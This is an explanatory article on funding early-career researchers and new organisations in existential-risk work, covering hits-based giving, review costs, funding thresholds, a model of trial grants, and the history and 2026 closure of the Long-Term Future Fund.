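# Small grants for early-career researchers and new organisations in existential-risk work

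## Why fund people and organisations that have not yet shown results

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The entry *Existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, lists asteroids and supervolcanoes as natural examples, and unaligned artificial intelligence (AI) and accidents with synthetic biology as human-made ones. Nuclear war is another candidate. A few charitable funders support work to reduce these risks. One of them, the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, began to fund AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it at first lacked both people to fund and a clear idea of what they should do.

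A malaria charity can compare villages with and without its nets, but funders of existential-risk work cannot compare the world with and without a research grant to see whether it prevented a catastrophe. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a study of how to value such grants that appeared in July 2026 but dates from some years earlier, therefore lists randomised trials as impossible. Funders instead rely on indirect measures such as papers, changes in policy, or people who enter the field and stay. They also inspect an applicant's track record, meaning past work of the same kind as the work proposed. Early-career researchers and new organisations have no track record, so funders have to decide how much money should go to them and how much to those who have already delivered.

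Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025 through more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. The Long-Term Future Fund, an open fund for small grants that ran from 2017 to 2026, gave an average of $34,600 per grant in the year to March 2023. The small grants discussed here range from roughly $1,000 to $150,000 and usually go to one person or a new team.

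### What a small grant buys

A small grant mostly pays for a few months in which the recipient does not have to earn a living some other way. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes invented but representative applications from 2023, and the amounts give a fair idea of what that time costs.

| Recipient | What the money pays for | Price |
|---|---|---|
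| Student | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| Student | Part of the cost of a master's degree in philosophy, after a bachelor's thesis on existential risk | $12,000 |
| Career changer | Training and research in AI safety for a PhD graduate in cybersecurity | $50 an hour |
| Independent researcher | A year for a computer scientist to look for new ways in which advanced models fail | $55,000 |
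| Independent researcher | A year to develop a new method for interpreting AI models | $120,000 |
| Visiting expert | Three weeks of joint work with a biosecurity team | $4,000 |
| Mid-career engineers | Places for 10 to 20 people at a conference on reducing biological risk | $15,000 |

A career transition grant pays for a person's living costs or study while they move into work on existential risk. A grant to a new organisation typically pays for a pilot. EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in August 2026 that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs.

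Applicants for these grants are a select group, but many are hard to tell apart. Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a common borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a very selective university, with some signs of interest and above-average ability "but nothing exceptional". This person might want six to twelve months of funding for a project that excites a mentor but not the fund's managers.

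### The case for paying early

A small grant to an unknown person is partly a way to find out how well they do the work. If it goes badly, the funder stops, having lost a few months of the person's living costs. If it goes well, the funder can give more, this time with results to judge by. Option value is the value of being free to decide later, and the value of information is the gain from deciding with better evidence. Both depend on somebody reading the results and acting on them. A funder that never reviews its grantees' work or gives more to the good ones wastes the option, though employers and other funders can still use the evidence.

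An early grant may also lead to years of further work. A grant of $30,000 that moves a capable 24-year-old into biosecurity permanently costs very little per year of work. Early grants can also help organisations grow. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some people around Stanford. It had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That first grant was $250,000, which is more than most newcomers receive. The example also comes from a funder reviewing its own successes, so it shows how much an early grant can lead to, but not how often this happens.

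The argument from later work also depends on recipients having time to do that work. The same letter describes growing attention at Coefficient Giving to the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years. If the danger comes within the next five years, a grant based on what someone might do over a thirty-year career is much harder to justify.

The impact of a grant also depends on whether someone else would have funded the work. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it, and it tends to be large where institutions require a track record that beginners cannot have. A former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that small grants to individuals were "fairly neglected" when the fund began to make them. That has changed, at least for AI. *Closing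 the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's closing announcement, says there were few other funders of AI safety in 2017 and describes several high-volume programmes now, including some for career transitions, so a newcomer to AI safety who is turned away by one funder today can apply to others.

EA Funds nevertheless sees a gap in small grants, because many institutions still do not make grants of $25,000. It also expects people who have grown rich on AI to give a great deal, citing an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. The limit would then be absorptive capacity, the amount that a field's people and organisations can spend well. EA Funds therefore argues that organisations that could use large grants in two years need small ones now. It was raising money for a new fund when it wrote this, and the estimate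 is a forecast, but an organisation does have to exist before anyone can give it $5 million.

### Hits-based giving

The best-known defence of this sort of risk is Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It argues for hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few very large successes are expected to make up for the failures. Karnofsky was prepared to back work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) was high enough. He compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He would rank them equally because each prevents 500 deaths in expectation.

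Karnofsky cited history as a reason to expect the gains from long shots to outweigh the losses. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill when hardly anyone else would. He also argued that philanthropists are unusually free to wait decades and to support ideas that look odd, because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. He compared this kind of giving to venture capital. *High risk high reward philanthropy applying venture capital* reports that about a fifth of the deals in the best-performing funds bring in 90% of the returns, while 40% of venture deals lose money.

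Some of the rules he drew from this would look reckless elsewhere. A funder looking for hits should not demand strong evidence, expert agreement or a case that is convincing on paper, since the best opportunities may have none of these. As safeguards, he instead wanted the funder to know the field deeply, leave decisions to very few people, think through the best and worst plausible outcomes, and understand why other funders have held back.

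This argument supports funding newcomers less than it seems to, because it favours risky projects, and a risky project may have a very experienced person behind it. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, in the rewritten version now on the funder's site, gives David Baker as an example. He was already a leader in protein design when the funder backed his unproven plans for machine learning in 2017, seven years before his Nobel Prize. A better precedent for betting on inexperience is the funder's decision in 2015 to hire Lewis Bollard, a couple of years out of law school, to run its giving on farm animals. The funder said publicly at the time that it worried he might not have the experience, and it now counts him among its great successes.

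The historical cases also leave out how many grants were made in total. If nine grants in ten achieve nothing, the tenth has to achieve ten times as much per dollar as a safe grant for the ten together to match ten safe ones, and a list of famous successes cannot show whether it does. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a response from late 2016, proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to have it done.

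### The case for backing a record

Even the people who run early-stage funds expect most recipients to produce little. EA Funds told prospective donors that most grants from its new fund would "return little or nothing". If a team with good results could use the same money, the newcomer should have to show why it is the better choice.

Track records are still useful evidence. Coefficient Giving says one of its most consistent findings is that "past performance predicts future results", and it looks for a history of execution or insight even when the project itself is risky. Founders Pledge, which runs a fund for catastrophic risks, including nuclear ones, lists organisational strength among its criteria. New grantees also take far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar at first than existing ones, as Coefficient Giving's CEO acknowledges in the same letter that praises early bets. He thinks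 they can make up for this later with more capacity and impact, and expects his teams to disagree about how much time to spend on them in 2026.

A proven team may achieve less with another $100,000 than it has, on average, with the same amount in the past. It may have already funded its best ideas, or be unable to hire.

Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, so its errors would not cancel out. It treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants. The risk is greatest with newcomers, because funders have less evidence to correct their optimism. Adverse selection makes the problem worse, since applicants whom better-informed funders have rejected make up a larger share of those who reach the next funder. A project without backers may be a good one that others have overlooked, or several people may have examined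 it closely and rejected it, and the two cases look the same from outside.

Hits-based calculations usually count a failed grant as zero, but some failures do harm. A clumsy advocacy campaign, for example, can set back the policy it was meant to advance. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* acknowledges that the AI safety community as a whole may have done more harm than good, by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become and so encouraging companies to build it. The risk of harm is a much stronger objection to funding a novice's public campaign, or careless publication about pathogens, than to funding four months of reading and coding. It is a reason to refuse certain kinds of project from people without experience, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to give a physics student $7,500.

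### What it costs to judge a small grant

Reviewing an application costs about the same whether the applicant wants $35,000 or $1 million. Suppose that a review costs $2,000, which is about 6% of the smaller grant and 0.2% of the larger. Reviews then pay for themselves if they stop one worthless grant in every 17 or 18 reviewed at $35,000, or one in every 500 at $1 million.

The $2,000 figure has some basis. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in its early years, estimated the administrative cost at about that much per grant and later lowered his estimate to $1,000, as he explained in a discussion under *Effective Altruism Funds Project Updates*. A reply there put processing at around $750 per grant, plus perhaps $2,000 to $4,000 for the time four evaluators were donating. These are all rough guesses. Assessing an applicant whom nobody on the committee knows can take another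 five to ten hours of interviews and reference checks.

Reviewing applications that are then rejected also costs money. In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 263. Spending $2,000 to review each one would have cost nearly $1.8 million, or 19% of the $9.1 million it gave away. In practice, funds review applications lightly, and *Thresholds* estimates the Long-Term Future Fund's effort at around an hour per grant. Applicants spend time too. *What is the overhead of grantmaking* estimates that, in a round at another fund with an extraordinary number of applications, applicants spent dozens of hours on failed applications for each successful one. Grants to individuals can also raise legal questions that grants to established charities do not, and the fund's closing announcement says such cases took a disproportionate amount of time.

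Large funders have good reason not to consider small applications, and small funders to judge them quickly, but neither practice helps good applicants who are still unknown.

### Where a funder sets its minimum

A funder with more plausible applications than money needs a funding threshold, the score or expected value below which it rejects an application. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* explains the logic of setting one by distinguishing what preventing a catastrophe is worth from what a funder should be willing to pay for a small reduction in its risk. It uses headphones as an example. A good pair may be worth $6,000 or more to its owner in health and productivity, but paying that much would be foolish when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a grant can look like a bargain compared with the value of all future lives and still be a poor buy if another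 grant would reduce risk by the same amount for less, so a funder should judge each grant against the best other use of the money.

The study's numbers are less helpful for small grants. It divides the money available to the field (assumed to be $3 billion to $15 billion) by the total risk (7% to 30%), and gets about $5.4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. A funder should enthusiastically support work at that cost or less, and should always refuse if the same reduction costs around $3 billion. A $35,000 grant would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly one part in 1.5 million to meet the first threshold, but only by one part in 860 million to avoid certain refusal. Nobody can tell those two reductions apart by reading a career changer's application. The study's inputs are several years old, but newer ones would not solve this problem.

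Funders of small grants use a cruder method. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, which had been between 2.0 and 2.5 and rose to 2.9 in 2023 when donations ran short. A funder that can save its money also has to compare today's applicants with future ones, and *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) discusses the threshold in that situation. In both cases the threshold depends on how much money is available, so the same person with the same plan can be funded one year and rejected the next.

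### Ten trials and one strong newcomer

Suppose the best alternative to funding newcomers is to give a proven team another $100,000, which it would turn into 3 units of value, however the funder measures it. One in ten newcomers is strong and would turn $100,000 into 20 units. The other nine would produce nothing, and the funder cannot tell from applications which newcomers are strong.

Giving newcomers $100,000 each yields an average of 2 units per grant, which is worse than the proven team. Suppose the funder instead gives ten newcomers $30,000 each and watches what they do. The funder spends $300,000 on these trials, identifies the strong newcomer, and gives them another $100,000. The total is $400,000 for 20 units, or 5 units per $100,000. The gain comes entirely from not giving $100,000 to the other nine.

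If the trials miss half of the strong newcomers, the gain disappears. The funder still pays $300,000 for every ten trials but makes the larger grant only half the time, so on average it spends $350,000 for 10 units. That is about 2.9 units per $100,000, slightly less than the proven team produces.

The calculation assumes that nobody produces anything during a trial and that no weak newcomer passes one by mistake. The table shows how far each number can change, with the others fixed, before funding trials does no better than funding the proven team.

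| Assumption | In the example | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newcomers who are strong | 10% | 5.3% |
| Share of strong newcomers whom trials identify | 100% | 53% |
| Price of a trial | $30,000 | about $57,000 |
| Value from a strong newcomer per $100,000 | 20 units | 12 units |
| Share of weak newcomers who pass by mistake | 0% | 30% |
| Harm done by a batch of ten | 0 units | 8 units |

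Modest errors add up, even though each of these margins looks comfortable on its own. If trials identify 80% of strong newcomers and let through 10% of weak ones, they give 3.4 units per $100,000, which is barely enough to justify running them. The case for trials therefore depends heavily on their accuracy and on whether strong newcomers are as rare and as good as the example supposes. A funder can hardly know the latter before it has run many trials.

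Assuming that newcomers produce nothing during the trial understates the return on funding them. If the strong newcomer is fully productive from the first day, their trial yields 6 units, and trials that miss half of the strong newcomers give about 4.6 units per $100,000 instead of 2.9. That is optimistic for someone who is spending those months learning. Follow-up money matters at least as much. If a strong newcomer can use $200,000 at the same rate of output, the result rises from 5 to 8 units per $100,000, or from 2.9 to 5 with the less accurate trials, because the cost of the search is spread over more good work. A funder that pays for trials and then has nothing left for the person it finds gets little for its money, unless somebody else funds that person.

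The comparison depends on whether the grantees would have found the money elsewhere. If half of the strong newcomers would have, the 5 units fall to 2.5. But the proven team might also have found it elsewhere, probably more easily.

Luck also affects the results of a fund this size. On average, one newcomer in ten is strong, but about a third of batches of ten will contain none, so a fund that judged by one such batch would give up on a method that works.

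## An open fund for small grants: the Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million, or an average of roughly $42,000. Most of the people who chose these grants did so in a few hours a week alongside other jobs, which led to many of the fund's later problems.

### From organisations to individuals

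Under its first manager, Nick Beckstead, the fund gave mainly to established organisations. In late 2018 a new team began to make speculative grants to individuals, and the fund later listed Beckstead among its advisers. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, of which 20 went to individuals. These 20 grants averaged about $34,000, made up 73% of the money, and paid for work such as videos about AI safety, a one-day biosecurity summit, postdoctoral research in psychology and a good deal of independent study. The other three went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills and received $150,000, and to MIRI and Ought, which worked on AI safety and received $50,000 each.

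The managers voted separately and then discussed the applications, and whoever was keenest on a grant publicly explained the reasons for it. Oliver Habryka defended a grant of $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction about scientific thinking, as prizes for about 650 contestants at mathematics olympiads. He was confident about the book's effect on readers and about giving it to young mathematicians. He was less sure that the applicant's team could carry out the plan, because he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him. But he thought the plan could do little harm, and the team was working with groups that had done similar things.

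For other grants in the round, managers relied more on personal knowledge. One manager recommended three grants of $30,000 for independent AI safety research, partly because he learned a lot whenever he talked to the applicants. He disclosed that he had founded a software company with one of them. Habryka recommended another $30,000 for a PhD student. He doubted the student's research direction but liked how the student read the mathematics, published ideas early and asked for criticism. He wrote that he would probably not have supported the grant, or not at that size, without endorsements from researchers he trusted.

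Asking trusted people is a reasonable way to judge technical work that you can't judge yourself, but it also favours anyone those people have already met. The fund took some care over the closest ties. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) notes that one manager did not vote on a researcher he was mentoring.

### Applications at any time

When Asya Bergal joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and ran three rounds a year. In each round, it received about 50 applications and had about $450,000 to give. She became chair in February 2021. Her biggest change was to let people apply at any time. EA Funds invited requests for $1,000 to $500,000 and offered to make grants anonymously, without a public report. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Bergal guesses that accepting applications at any time considerably increased the fund's impact, because it brought in projects that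 couldn't wait for another funder's deadline or didn't fit another funder's remit.

The Long-Term Future Fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, a report on 16 months of the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
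| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total given | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $34,600 |

The fund grew by making more grants rather than larger ones. The share of applicants it funded almost doubled, even as applications increased. It had far more money to give, and its managers thought the applications were getting better.

### How the fund decided

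The chair assigned each application to one manager, called its principal investigator. Managers rejected some applications without a full assessment. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that passed this initial screening, which implies that about a quarter were screened out. The principal investigator then weighed the likely benefits, possible harms and cost, sometimes after consulting referees or outside experts, and scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. If the average score passed the threshold, the grant still had to pass legal checks by the charity that housed the fund.

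Scores of 4, 3 and 1 average 2.67, which met the threshold of 2.5 in June 2023 but not the threshold of 2.9 that August. Averaging also favours applications that managers agree on. If two managers give an application 5 and a third gives it −2, it averages 2.67 and ranks below one that all three score 3. This is a drawback for a fund that hopes for rare, large successes, because managers may well disagree about a brilliant but odd idea.

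Often, though, only one manager scored an application. By 2023 a single manager looked at most applications, with Bergal as second reader. In the spring of 2021, when the fund still decided in rounds, five of its six managers had scored a $35,000 grant for AI safety research, and four of them had given it the maximum.

The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged another limit of the scores. Managers were mainly trying to judge whether an application would reach the funding threshold, so they scored carefully only near it. A grant scored 4.5 might be worth ten times as much as one scored 3.5, or barely more. The scores were precise enough to decide whether to fund an application, but they were not forecasts of which grants would be most successful, so the fund could not later use them as a serious test of its foresight.

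Managers also had to estimate what a researcher's time was worth. In 2021 Adam Gleave considered a request from a PhD student whose stipend came to about $21,000 a year. He expected another $20,000 a year to buy two to eight extra productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. For a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, he would happily pay $50 an hour, would probably pay $100 and leaned against paying $200, though these figures could change by a factor of four depending on the candidate's strength. Habryka's simpler rule for full-time stipends was to offer about 30% less than the person would earn in industry. He wanted to avoid losing good people to companies without attracting applicants who saw a grant as a salary with little supervision.

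### What each threshold admitted

In August 2023 Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and calculated the cost of funding everything above each threshold. Linch Zhang based the fund's invented examples on this ranking, to show donors what the fund would support if it lowered the threshold.

| Threshold | When it applied | Money needed for six months | An invented grant that it admits |
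|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | From August 2023 | Between $1 million and $5 million | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | About $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | About $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to try a new area, after an earlier training grant without substantial results |

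The $85,000 case fits poorly with the idea of small grants as cheap trials, which depends on stopping when a trial goes badly. At a threshold of 2.0, the fund would have funded the applicant again, for a full year, although the first grant had led to little. The second grant could be defended as a new trial, because the applicant was moving to a different kind of research, but it is easier to excuse weak results when money is plentiful. When the fund raised its threshold at the end of 2022, Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new level would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

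The threshold moved so much because the fund smoothed its spending over months but not years. Its managers did not consider themselves experts on when the field should spend its money, and thought large foundations could invest unspent donations better than the fund could. Donors had also complained about slow spending.

By July 2023 the fund held less than $1 million and was spending about that much each month. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, EA Funds asked the public for about $2.7 million to support the fund for six months, and Open Philanthropy added two dollars for every dollar from other donors. Meanwhile the managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of grants that had passed the threshold. At least one applicant seems not to have been told about the hold. In a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report, someone who had applied in April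 wrote that they had emailed twice in four months without an answer, and the fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* (November 2024) describes nine more invented cases, which illustrate the applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. The requests range from $6,000 to $175,000. The smallest would pay an industry researcher to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. A biosecurity specialist who had already advised DNA companies and proposed screening guidelines that international consortia adopted wanted $105,000 to spend ten months on security standards for machines that make DNA. A legal scholar wanted $25,000 to finish a book on AI governance, and the largest request would cover three years of a PhD.

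These people look much more accomplished than the recent graduate whom Zhang had described as a common borderline case a year earlier. The fund may have become more selective, but part of the difference may come from how the applicants were described, since the 2023 examples said little about them and the later ones read like summaries of their CVs. The fund also didn't say which of the nine it would accept, and one reader complained about this. Its decisions could have shown donors whether it preferred to spend $6,000 on some weekends or $105,000 on a specialist with a track record.

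### Part-time assessors

Fund managers usually worked three to ten hours a week, and Bergal suspected the figure was falling. The official minimum was five, but in practice people worked less. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Parikh, to cover all its funds. With fixed rounds, managers could set aside time for a busy stretch three times a year. Rolling applications gave them a stream of separate deadlines instead, and regular hours were hard to count on because nobody was formally anyone's boss.

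In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost a large new source of grants. More people applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and each decision became harder because there was less money elsewhere. Bergal became a bottleneck because she assigned applications, chased deadlines and checked the work of managers, who were often new. The newer the manager, the longer she needed for each application. She felt that the fund had turned from a lively forum into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

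The median reply took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a small number of people waited a very long time. A month is quick for a grantmaker, but the fund could not guarantee it, and applicants who have to accept or turn down a job by a certain date need a guarantee more than a short typical wait. Bergal changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss their deadline and advise them to apply elsewhere too.

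Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reached similar conclusions in an outside review the same year. It found that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but that its replies were slow and its written reasoning was thin. It attributed both problems mainly to the difficulty of expanding the team as applications grew. It still recommended the fund, along with one run by Longview Philanthropy. It said it knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, though few funds in the field are open to the public.

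Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, was more critical in a comment on Bergal's post. She wrote that managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or support, so they relied on their own networks and other people's impressions. In her account, this made known applicants much more likely to get money. The fund easily found people from effective altruism and the neighbouring rationalist community, but was much less likely to notice good candidates from outside.

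Kagan thought the shortage of time also affected which projects got money. A new organisation with a large budget or an unfamiliar plan takes far longer to assess than a student who wants a stipend. So the fund favoured individuals, and when it considered an ambitious new organisation, it tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. She gave no acceptance rates for known and unknown applicants, so the size of the bias is unclear. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect the people an open fund is meant to find. She proposed a full-time chair, more support, and managers with more time, even if they had less expertise.

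Another commenter, Joel Becker, asked why the fund didn't make hiring easier by requiring less expertise. He reasoned that if the applications near the threshold are all worth about the same, choosing wrongly among them does little harm. Bergal replied that assessors she considered weaker sometimes rejected a grant she thought really good, or missed a reason why one was bad. She often couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she read the whole application herself, which made the bottleneck worse. She was confident that a lower bar for managers would lead to worse grants by her own standards, but she didn't know how much worse, and she acknowledged that faster decisions might be worth it.

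Parikh disagreed that borderline grants are all alike. He wrote that many have a wide range of possible results, and that some look harmless to one assessor but damaging to a more experienced one. The fund had tried hiring people it was less excited about, which made him less keen to take on more managers close to the hiring bar. He preferred to create junior posts with proper supervision. Becker himself suggested a similar arrangement, in which junior assessors would learn to rate the risk of harm, decide alone where it was low and pass the rest to a senior colleague. This might well suit grants that pay for study, where the likely loss is only the money.

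Bergal and Parikh explained why less skilled assessors didn't help, but Kagan's complaint was largely that managers had too few hours. A manager with the usual expertise and four times as many hours could interview strangers, find referees outside the usual circle and work through a new organisation's budget. Bergal agreed that a full-time chair was one obvious improvement, but skilled people willing to give up their own work were hard to find, and she was not sure that they should give it up.

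### Fewer public reasons

The 2019 essays took a lot of time to write. Habryka had written his at length because he thought funders in effective altruism told applicants too little, and he hoped that explaining his thinking fully would help people predict later decisions. As applications increased, Bergal stopped requiring such reports and the fund moved to a public database of grants. She hoped individual managers would keep publishing their reasoning, but few did without encouragement, and she later thought this should have been obvious.

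Bergal also let grantees keep their grants private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked for this. Their grants were worth $1.41 million, about 11% of what the fund recommended. People can have good reasons for wanting privacy, and Bergal believed the change brought in better applications. She described a trade-off between making more good grants and adding to the community's knowledge of grantmaking. She had always cared more about making good grants, and accepted that others might not.

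The loss may be larger than her account suggests. Donors could learn from the 2019 reports that one manager had once run a company with a grantee, or that another had approved a project without knowing the applicant, but a one-line database entry doesn't include such details. Giving What We Can also criticised the amount and quality of the reasoning that the fund recorded, so the managers had less to consult when they wanted to know why they had made a grant.

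### When other funders have said no

Adverse selection worked in two directions, as the fund received applicants whom others had rejected and its own rejected applicants went on to newer funders. Gleave described the first problem in 2021, when he explained his reluctance to pay for PhDs. Most strong candidates can get money from governments, universities or their supervisors' grants, so few of them need a small fund. He nevertheless recommended $250,000 for one student, because the student's lack of other funding had nothing to do with ability. As a foreign applicant to British universities, the student was ineligible for most of the usual funding and would have lost a year by waiting for the rest. The student received five PhD offers.

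By 2023 several new funders had appeared, and some rich donors wanted to choose their own grants. Linch Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned them that if a fairly well-known project still had no money, somebody had quite possibly looked at it and decided against it. He gave examples, with details changed or merged to protect the people involved. An academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was routine. An impressive applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and had not explained why. Others had produced mediocre work, which he thought might be the most common reason for rejection on his list. In a few cases he found credible evidence of serious misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data.

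Some donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded projects because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would do so, only more slowly. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

Zhang had practical and ethical reasons for not publishing such rejections. A rejection may rest on confidential information, takes time to write up, and could humiliate someone with less power than the funder. Publishing rejections could also turn one fund's doubtful opinion into everyone's opinion, and would make good people afraid to apply. He had also picked dramatic cases, whereas most rejected projects don't promise enough for their price. But in one of his examples, he had minor worries about an applicant, another funder paid without checking, and as far as he could later tell, none of the worries came true.

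How strongly a rejection counts against a project depends on why the funder rejected it. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are good, and a well-informed funder backs 30 of the good ones and 10 of the others. Only 10 of the 60 it rejects are good, so the share of good projects left for the next funder falls from 40% to 17%. If the first funder can afford only half of the projects it likes, chosen at random, it rejects 80, of which 25, or 31%, are good. A rejection is therefore much weaker evidence against a project when the fund is short of money, and the Long-Term Future Fund was very short in August 2023, when Zhang wrote.

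Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for small grants, doubted that the problem deserved much effort. Like Karnofsky, he compared such grants to early investment in start-ups. Jeff Kaufman objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do harm. Chen answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so funding all of them produces a gain of 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding all of them produces a loss of 1,000. He believed the first was closer to the truth, but neither man offered data.

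Chen's own company, the prediction-market site Manifold, looked unpromising to some funders. The start-up programme Y Combinator turned it down, but the blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme backed it, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave its founders $200,000 in February 2022. Zhang recommended that grant mainly as a bet on three good engineers. More than a year later, he thought the team was doing well but was less sure of the grant's value, partly because funding had become much scarcer.

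Funders could reduce the problem by talking to each other. Alexander proposed a private channel where they could ask about an applicant, and Linch Zhang said he was working on something similar. Parikh said the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been exchanging information for about a year, though data protection made this difficult for most applications. Chen pointed out that each enquiry delays the applicant's answer and interrupts two busy people. He thought asking was worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000, and had checked with other funders on about two of Manifund's first 20 grants.

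Another commenter worried that rumours too weak to publish could do more damage in such a channel, where a handful of funders would repeat them to each other in private. Zhang wanted to share only things another funder could not easily find out, such as evidence of bad character or a specialist's view of the work. He would not tell other funders that a proposal had merely missed the threshold. This seems right, since a narrow miss in a poor year is very weak evidence about a project.

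The fund did not usually give rejected applicants reasons as detailed as those in Zhang's examples, so they had little guidance on how to improve. Zhang regretted this and said he would like to give more feedback if the fund had about three times its capacity. An unexplained rejection is a bigger problem for newcomers than for established organisations, because newcomers have few results to show the next funder.

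### The closure

In August 2026 the remaining managers decided to leave, and closed the fund instead of handing it to successors. Parikh, who led the fund by then, gives his own reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and says his colleagues may not all share them. He was not convinced that the field's main shortage was time to evaluate grants, even with billions of dollars on the way. He thought it more important to notice ideas that others had overlooked and act on them decisively. He doubted that full-time grantmakers could learn to do this well, because they spend too little time building organisations or doing technical research, and rarely understand an area deeply without years of earlier experience in it.

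The slow replies of 2023 were partly a result of the fund's reliance on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. Parikh wrote that small grants in particular benefit from dedicated staff, who can get through many applications and coordinate with the people handling payments. A fund of this kind therefore needs practitioners for their judgement and full-time staff for speed, and he did not claim to have found a way to get both from the same people. He and the other managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders choose grants together.

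Legal constraints also irritated Parikh. EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had planned to merge in July 2025, and by 2026 the fund's grants carried legal and reputational risks for CEA. Most grants caused no difficulty, but some of those that excited Parikh most went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. He noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to suit what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but preferred not to work within it.

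About $3.7 million remained. A quarter of it, roughly $0.9 million, went to seed the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with full-time staff. The old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so, for existing applicants and the first round of Lightcone Commons. They would be sending donors' money through a platform that one of them had founded, so Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have come to as much as $140,000. A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought fees were the smaller part of the problem. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people handing out the money, as was also true in 2019.

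Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and did not want a new team to inherit a reputation it had not earned. Giving What We Can took the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) and did not extend its earlier recommendation to the new fund, which has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. Donations that Giving What We Can received before October 2026 could still go to the old fund, which planned a last round of grants for late 2026. The new fund accepts applications at any time, as the old one did, but for now it supports biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI, so newcomers who want funding for a few months' work on pandemics or nuclear war will usually have to apply elsewhere.

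## What became of the fund's early grantees

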